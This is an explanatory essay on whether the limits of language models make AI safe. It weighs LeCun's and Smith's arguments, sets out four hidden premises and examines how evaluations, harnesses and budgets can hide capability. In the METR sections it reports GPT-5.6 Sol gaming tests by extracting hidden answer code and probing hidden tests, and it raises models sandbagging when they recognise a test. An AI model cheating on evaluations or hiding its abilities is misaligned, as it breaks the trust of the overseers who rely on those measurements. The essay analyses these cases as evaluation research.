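# Do the Limits of Language Models Make AI Safe?

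## What is the inference from weak AI to safe AI?

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text, and now often on images and practical tasks, to produce text, computer code or actions. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. Since then, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued about how much harm such systems could do, including whether they might help people build weapons or break into computers, escape their operators' control, or eventually destroy humanity. People often respond to all these worries by pointing out that language models invent facts, make mistakes in long plans and misread simple requests. They argue that such an error-prone technology cannot be very dangerous.

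This view has support in policy circles. The Brookings Institution commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) observed that policymakers tended to dismiss talk of human extinction as speculative. It approved of this for now because, it argued, AI companies were not very close to building a system that could threaten us. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what "safe" means and on steps that people who argue this way usually leave unstated.

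### The argument in its holders' words

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of this inference. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computer science's Nobel Prize, for research on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Climateer Investing's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) reposts a February 2024 article on his views from the news site Observer. In Observer's summary, LeCun holds that the widespread fear of powerful models is largely imaginary because current technology is nowhere near the intelligence of a human, or even of a cat. He pointed out that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little.

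That May a researcher who was leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to learn how to control AI far more intelligent than people. LeCun replied on X that someone should first have "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S." TechSpot reported that he found language models lacking persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He said so many people disagree with him because they are used to assuming that anyone who handles language well is smart, so a fluent machine seems smart to them too.

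Two more years of progress did not change LeCun's mind. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, a few days after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower race. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him calling language models "very limited" (the original is French) and no viable path to human-like intelligence. In the reporter's paraphrase, LeCun holds that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes, so he thinks mass cyberattacks and AI-run bioterrorism are unrealistic in the short term. He expects an intelligence greater than ours to emerge at some point, though not within three years. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), a *Fortune* interview published on 1 October, he was not worried "at all" about AI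 wiping out humanity. He was equally calm about the year's incidents of AI systems breaking into outside organisations, which he blamed on poor containment.

LeCun has a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the one about cats. He says that intelligence is not the same as a drive to dominate. He argues that the smartest humans are not the ones in charge, so even machines smarter than us would leave us the "apex species", a phrase The Decoder used in its headline *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. This argument does not depend on the limits of language models. It would be just as strong or weak if a model appeared tomorrow with a cat's memory and a physicist's grasp of the world. So showing that the limits do not protect us refutes only the part of LeCun's case that most people repeat.

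The economics writer Noah Smith developed the argument from weakness in more detail in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023). He listed ways humanity might die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered germs, robots and mass suicide, and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. He argued that nobody sensible would let a chatbot's text launch missiles, and that robots don't take orders in prose. He thought a terrorist who asked for a weapon recipe would probably get an invented one and blow himself up, while a correct recipe would have to be in the published literature already. On persuasion, he argued that cults and despots already talk people into terrible things, and that a chatbot's first bad suggestions would put everyone on guard. Smith allowed that some other kind of AI might be deadly.

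One of Smith's readers replied that hardly anyone who works on AI safety believed the claim he was refuting. The reader wrote that they were worried by what chatbots revealed about the speed of progress, the race between companies and the difficulty of controlling such systems. Some of Smith's premises are also out of date. He wrote that language models act only when a person prompts them and that nobody knew how to make them autonomous, which was a fair description in 2023 but no longer is.

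### Ability, reliability and the gaps between them

Agents have made Smith's description outdated. An agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes actions over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, describes how the company's researchers use agents to launch and monitor the training runs of new models.

The capability of such a system is what it can do at its best, with good prompting and tools. Measured capability depends a great deal on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments called ARC-AGI-3 when the organisers used their standard harness. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which drew on OpenAI's own software. The higher score matters more for judging danger, since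 anyone who wants to misuse a model will look for the setup that works. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the headline number, which is right for a fair comparison between companies.

Reliability is how consistently a model does what it is capable of. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how the length of task a model can complete depends on the success rate required. Its staff record how long people take to do a large suite of tasks, then run models on the same tasks. From the results they calculate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long, according to figures that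 tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied from METR's report.

Another limit is uneven ability, or jaggedness, meaning that a model does very well at some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model from November 2026 that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. In the same month, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and also complained that AIs remained remarkably bad at writing. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but even a much smaller result would show that failure at one task is a poor guide to performance at another. Smith and LeCun both warn against the same kind of inference,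 from fluent talk to general intelligence.

### How weak were the models in late 2026?

The weaknesses are real, and in November 2026 several groups published new measurements of them.

In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. On tasks with checkable answers, the earlier trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's researchers asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,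 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, said the shortfall did not surprise him. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can mark the answer, but this is much harder where success is vague or takes a long time to see.

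Time horizons are also shorter on messy work. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 4 hours at an 80% success rate in early 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares this chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about the tasks their own researchers give to agents. At the same success rate, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that other writers extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

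Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. A specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a "four-hour" task may be less than half an hour's work for the person who normally does it. But even a factor of ten is well short of 33, and Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions and broken tools. His comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what a laboratory can let agents do unsupervised, but weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

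OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Staff told the company that they were still better than the models at choosing which research directions deserve attention. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same study, adds that one of them was not at all confident this would stay true for long.

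AI models fell short on two tests of professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from long tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), each task had an eight-hour limit, every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance.

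Nearly all of these results record whether a model finished a whole job alone, to a professional's satisfaction. They are much weaker evidence of what a model contributes when a person does the rest. That contribution seems to be large at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at the company was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there to reach that estimate. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate, and even sympathetic readers have asked for more data. It may be wrong by a good margin. Still, it is consistent with the finding that the same generation of systems cannot design one useful evaluation.

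### The four hidden premises

To get from a list of failures to the conclusion that AI is safe, a person has to accept four further claims:

1. The failure that people observe shows a real inability.
2. The inability will last for as long as the conclusion has to hold.
3. Serious harm needs the ability that is missing.
4. The weakness does no harm itself.

Models fail tests of long planning. If those failures reflect what the models can do, if nothing changes in the next few years, and if a devastating cyberattack requires the model to plan over many days, then no model will bring about such an attack in those years. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether the premises are true for that particular harm, ability and period. LeCun's comparison with a cat does not establish the premises because it does not specify a harm or a date.

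The fourth claim is logically redundant, because a harm that cannot occur without the missing ability cannot occur because that ability is missing either. But people who argue from weakness tend to think of a capable machine that does something terrible on purpose, or of a villain who uses one, and to overlook accidents caused by an inept machine. They are therefore unlikely to check the fourth claim unless it is stated separately.

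*Is the failure a real inability?* The makers of the GDPx benchmark say that safety filters, which stop a model from answering dangerous requests, lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) are left out, Astra moves from third place to first. A refusal looks the same as an inability in a table of scores. Cheating can also be mistaken for inability. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the time horizon depended heavily on how the staff treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies. In one task it had extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. An examiner may mark such a run as a failure, but it isn't evidence of incompetence.

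Confident statements about how long AI's limits will last have a discouraging record. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that "glitchy AI agents" were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, and that there was therefore "still plenty of time" to make advanced systems safe. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The commentary had respectable support. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Those researchers may yet be right, since a model can become a useful technician and still lack general intelligence. But the commentary's claim about time depended on agents being far from a technician's level, which did not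 stay true.

The inference from weak AI to safe AI assumes that a system needs the abilities it lacks in order to do harm. LeCun's talk at Sciences Po relied most heavily on this assumption, because he tied the dangers to an intelligence superior to our own. The assumption is at least plausible for human extinction, but looks much less plausible for smaller harms. A model can help a thief empty a bank account without understanding how a glass falls off a table, and a model without persistent memory can work from notes. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* replied to the cat comparison by remarking that a house cat can knock a computer off a desk. The remark shows that some harm needs very little intelligence, but leaves open how much damage a system can do before its limited intelligence prevents it from doing more.

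An AI's weaknesses can themselves cause harm. Smith's incompetent terrorist is funny because the mistake hurts the person who deserves it, but most mistakes don't work that way. According to Brookings, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, and whoever acts on an invented answer about a medicine or a contract bears the consequences. Astra 6.2, as thezvi describes it, is brilliant at a task but poor at guessing what its user meant by it. Such a model carries a risk that a less capable one would not, because people will trust it with more.

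Refuting one of the four claims shows only that this argument for safety fails for the harm in question. Showing that AI is dangerous requires separate evidence.

### Safe from what?

People use the same list of failures to support three different conclusions. The first is that language models pose no risk of extinction, meaning the death of everyone or nearly everyone. The second is that they pose no catastrophic risk. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, described harm on that scale when he told an interviewer there was a reasonable chance of "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people", or of the overthrow of the government, within six months. The third is that they pose no serious risk at all, which would also rule out deaths, injuries and ruinous losses among much smaller groups, such as the patients of one hospital or the customers of one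 bank.

Most people who reject the risk of extinction do not accept that last claim, and some say so. Brookings dismissed near-term extinction so that officials could spend most of their time on "more urgent AI risks". Smith, who claimed in the title only that chatbots would not destroy the human race, took it as common knowledge that they make things up and can quickly start acting badly. LeCun wants governments to regulate the uses of AI in sectors such as health care and transport through those sectors' existing rules, and there would be little reason to do so if AI could not hurt anyone there. The Decoder's article on his "apex species" post distinguishes the harm people may do with AI, such as making dangerous chemicals, from the harm a superior AI may do to people, and notes that his post answers only the second.

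The inference goes wrong when people use evidence for one conclusion to support another. Observer's 2024 summary went from a comparison with cats to the claim that fear of dangerous models in general was largely imaginary. At Sciences Po, the case against superhuman machines was extended to bioterrorism and mass cyberattacks, which a person could carry out with a system well short of superhuman. People alarmed about AI make the reverse mistake when they answer an argument about extinction with an example of fraud or a hacked server. Such an example refutes the claim that AI is harmless and can show that agents do things their operators did not intend, but it does not show that AI could cause human extinction.

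The four premises also weaken at different rates as the harm gets smaller. The third, that the harm requires the missing ability, is most believable for extinction, since killing everyone is very hard and would probably take long planning, physical resources and the defeat of people who fight back. The argument about extinction also depends most on the second premise, that the ability will stay missing, because a reassurance about extinction is worth little if it holds for only five years. Assessing a serious but local harm requires no forecast, since today's systems are already in use, but such a harm often doesn't require the missing ability, and the system's weakness may be its cause.

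The disagreement over extinction is more about timing than either side's language suggests. LeCun expects no superior intelligence within three years. Mother Jones treats Christiano's six-month timeline as an outlier and reports that even among the people who most fear such outcomes, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months. LeCun thinks a different kind of AI will have to come first, and many of the people he criticises think language models will help build it.

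## Does failing a test show that a model cannot do something?

A model may fail a test because the prompt was poor, because it lacked a tool it needed, or because it ran out of time. The first premise of the argument from weakness, that a model's failures show a real inability, therefore may not hold.

A pass is much stronger evidence than a failure, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something, while no number of failures can prove with the same certainty that it can't. A model that breaks into a test computer can break into that kind of computer, even if its next ten attempts fail. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine, since the model may have seen the solution in training, guessed luckily or cheated. METR's (2024) guidelines list signs of memorisation to look for, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution.

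### How much a failure should change our minds

A failed test is weaker evidence that a model can't do something if capable models often fail the same test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in software. She gives it a test that capable models pass 60% of the time and other models never pass, and the model fails. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be capable, and 120 of those would fail the test, along with all 700 of the others. So 120 of the 820 models that fail are capable, or about 15%. The failure has halved her estimate, but 15% is still much higher than people have in mind when they say that a model can't do something.

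Now suppose that capable models pass 95% of the time. Only 15 of the 300 capable models would fail, so a failure leaves about a 2% chance that the model is capable (15 out of 715). The evaluator began with the same belief and saw the same result, but her conclusion differs because the second test is better at detecting capable models. If capable models pass just 10% of the time, a failure lowers her estimate only from 30% to 28%. Many of the failures that people share online are similarly weak evidence about dangerous tasks, because someone typed one question into an ordinary chatbot and gave it no tools or second try.

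Repeated failures are better evidence, but they add up slowly. Suppose a model succeeds with the same probability *p* on every attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. So zero successes in ten tries are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a model that succeeds one time in four. Zero successes in 100 tries lower that limit to about 3%. Whether 3% is low enough depends on the harm. A fraudster who can make thousands of attempts could succeed many times at that rate, while someone who gets only one attempt would probably fail. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, perhaps because the harm would be catastrophic, an evaluator would need about 3,000 failures without a success.

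These limits apply to one task and one way of running the model. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on instructions containing many constraints and let them try five times. Taking the best of the five answers improved results only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent. Nearly all the answers were worded differently, but the models kept making the same mistakes. A criminal who tries again may therefore gain less than they would from independent attempts. An evaluator who runs one bad set-up 100 times also learns very little about what a better set-up would achieve.

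### What can hide a capability

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, describes the usual techniques. Testers prompt a model to break a task into parts and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI worries that without this work, testers will underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from the same model.

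METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a little more training, better software or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a model that refuses on ethical grounds, or one that never sees its full instructions because the software cut them short. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between because the fix helps on one kind of task and hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget on a long job. METR tells evaluators to repair spurious failures and run the test again, or even to count the run as a success. It described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. It also allowed that a "real" failure might happen because nobody had put in the work to build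 better software, so even this label doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

Poor prompting can make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers reported that further training had made a model 3 points worse at common-sense questions, and they saw this in all 12 versions they trained. When they asked the same 300 questions again and told the models to answer with a single letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew their claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

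Missing tools can hide much more of a model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. After another team, Project Naptime, built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Taking the first score as the model's limit would have understated its ability by a factor of 20.

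Too few attempts can also lower a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. Between the first submission and the best level the models reached, scores rose by about 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge across many fields. On the latter, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, but only 9 points without it. Someone attacking a computer often gets that kind of feedback without extra work, because a break-in either works or fails, while someone following a chemical recipe may need a laboratory to find out whether it works.

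Evaluators also limit how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write. For years, raising this limit made little difference because models got stuck early. That changed for computer security with the models of November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports tests that AISI ran with the company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, runs cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which an ordinary criminal could afford.

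AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, explains why small budgets mislead. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on security tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

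Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. METR's guidelines mention automatic scoring that marks correct answers wrong, missing files, and websites that block a model because it behaves like a bot. A model can also lose marks for a reasonable reading of ambiguous instructions. It may even underperform on purpose if it recognises a test and has some reason to hide what it can do.

### How much can people add without retraining a model?

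Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure these gains in a common unit: the extra computing power a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. Toolformer, for instance, a small model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that, on those benchmarks, the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power.

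"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews five kinds of technique for improving a trained model, which are tools, prompting, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. This matters for safety because very few organisations can train a leading model, but many can improve an existing one.

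Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. More training compute tends to improve performance across tasks, whereas a technique that helps with arithmetic may not help elsewhere. The models they studied are also long out of date, and developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their products, so outsiders may have less to add.

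In more recent tests of their own, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at much larger ones. The larger budgets raised scores by about 12 points on average on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the gain varied widely between models. They added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

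Another way to improve a weak model is to have a stronger one build its harness, the software that runs around it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large and reliable gains from this method across 72 runs. The stronger model works out the structure of the task once and writes it into the software, which leaves the weaker model with less to do. The researchers stress that the weaker model still needs raw reasoning ability to handle whatever the software leaves over. An evaluator who tests a weak model by itself may therefore miss what it could do with a stronger model's help.

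### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved that share of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organisers in September 2026, gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

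| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to keep earlier work usable. This difference affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

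OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger increase in its own tests of Astra, and ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

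The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models, but mixing the two sets of results makes comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The harness does not explain every failure, however. Sol reached only 38.3% with settings much like those that took Astra close to 100%. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap suggests that many of Sol's remaining failures reflected real limits. These failures are stronger evidence of limits than Sol's earlier ones because the better harness removed one other explanation. A near-perfect score does not prove much about dangerous abilities either. ARC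 Prize notes that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

That same summer, METR had a different problem with Sol that changing the harness could not easily solve. METR calculates time horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, so it has to decide how to score every run. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its basic harness. In some runs, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

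In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates, one for each way of scoring those runs:

- The evaluators normally count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- When they discarded the cheating runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours. The interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
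- When they counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate went beyond 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are far above that. A cheating run also doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly, so counting it as either a failure or a success requires an assumption.

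METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when a test doesn't give a usable result, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that progress has not suddenly jumped. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

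### What evaluations can and cannot show

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue from cases like the buffer-overflow test that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out all of its abilities. More training, better software or a new way of using the model may always turn a failure into a success. A model might even learn a missing skill while it works, from the material it is given.

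Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations can, in principle, assess whether people could misuse an existing model. Evaluators need to be better than potential attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they don't need to know everything the model could ever do. They can have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training or the chance to train it on dangerous tasks. They lose those advantages if attackers get the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because attackers can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not government agencies, which have money and expertise that outsiders cannot easily judge. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

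They are more pessimistic about systems that act on their own. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no tester could bring out. They also doubt that tests of today's models can reliably predict what later ones will do. Developers often hope to see a harmless version of a dangerous ability before the dangerous one appears, but the two could appear together. Evaluators can also test only for dangers they have thought of.

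Their claim about upper bounds is right if it means that a failed test can never prove that a model lacks an ability. But they also write that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities", which goes too far as a general rule. In the example of the test that capable models pass 95% of the time, a single failure cut the chance that the model was capable from 30% to 2%, which is strong evidence. The difficulty is knowing how often capable models would pass.

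### When a failure does count

Evaluators can partly check whether a model that fails a test really lacks the ability by testing their own methods. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend first running the whole procedure on a well-understood model. They also suggest trying it on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators regularly recover hidden abilities, we have more reason to believe them when they find nothing in another model. But an ability that researchers deliberately hid may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows about.

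Testers can also check whether extra effort still improves a model's results. METR (2026) compared its default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, and found no sign that either beat the defaults for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This is consistent with the jump on ARC-AGI-3, because better software helps most when the old software was holding the model back. AI4AI at Test-Time similarly found the largest gains where the weaker model was making correctable errors.

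Raising a model's budget offers a similar check, because a failure is much more informative once a larger budget no longer improves results. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the largest budget in common use and gained 0.3 points. On the simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before the budget limit, which they took as a sign that it had reached the limit of its abilities. But on AISI's smaller hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a failure there may only mean that the evaluators stopped too soon. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues add that a model that stops improving under their method might still improve under another.

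People can reasonably say that a model cannot do a task if evaluators have given it good tools, removed its refusals, raised the budget until scores stopped rising, checked the transcripts for avoidable errors, and still seen no success in many attempts. Few of the failures cited to show that AI is harmless come from tests like this. When one does, the conclusion applies only to the model as it was tested, and developers who use it as evidence of safety have to show that the test resembles the danger they are worried about.

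How much a failed test shows also depends on who might cause the harm. Careful testers can expect to do better than an amateur who wants to steal from a few hundred people, so their failure is good evidence that he would fail too. It is weaker evidence about a government preparing an attack that could kill thousands, because its experts may get more out of the model than the testers did. A failed test is least reassuring about extinction scenarios in which a future AI acts against its makers, because the AI might use abilities that no tester had found.

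## Do the limits of language models last?

A careful test can show at most that a particular model lacks an ability at the time of the test. The second premise of the argument from weakness is that the inability will last for as long as the conclusion has to hold. Someone who concludes that language models will never endanger humanity must therefore assume that the inability is permanent.

People who argue that these limits will last usually point to things models have failed at for years. Some also claim that systems built this way could never do certain things, however much developers spend on them.

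### Three hard tests

Researchers keep building tests that current models fail, and on three of the hardest, scores have risen very quickly:

| Test | What a model has to do | Early score | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions, in as few actions as people need | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
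| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

The early ARC-AGI-2 score comes from François Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test. The later one comes from a table OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model, so it deserves a little more caution. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are easier to compare because the organisers checked both. They had recorded 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, so the rise did not come from one unusual model. Astra's 62.7% is the lower of its two scores and comes from the standard harness.

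FrontierMath is harder to interpret because Epoch AI changed the problems between the two scores. The early score is for the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures. If 21 of the original 50 (42%) were faulty and impossible to score on, the two or three problems that the best early model solved would be about 9% of the remaining 29, instead of 5% of the full set. Even on that generous assumption, the correction explains only a few percentage points of a rise of more than 90. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer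 distinguish strong models from one another.

High scores can also mislead when the test questions were in a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Human contestants did better on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. The researchers suspected that the 2024 questions were in the training data. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping questions private, as ARC Prize does with most of its games.

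The three tests are a biased sample of what models were once bad at. Their designers chose problems that a computer can mark, and training by trial and error works best on such problems. People also notice a score that jumps from 3% to 95% more than a weakness that nobody has measured. So the three histories are strong evidence that a measurable weakness on checkable problems won't last for years, but much weaker evidence about other weaknesses.

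### What models still get wrong

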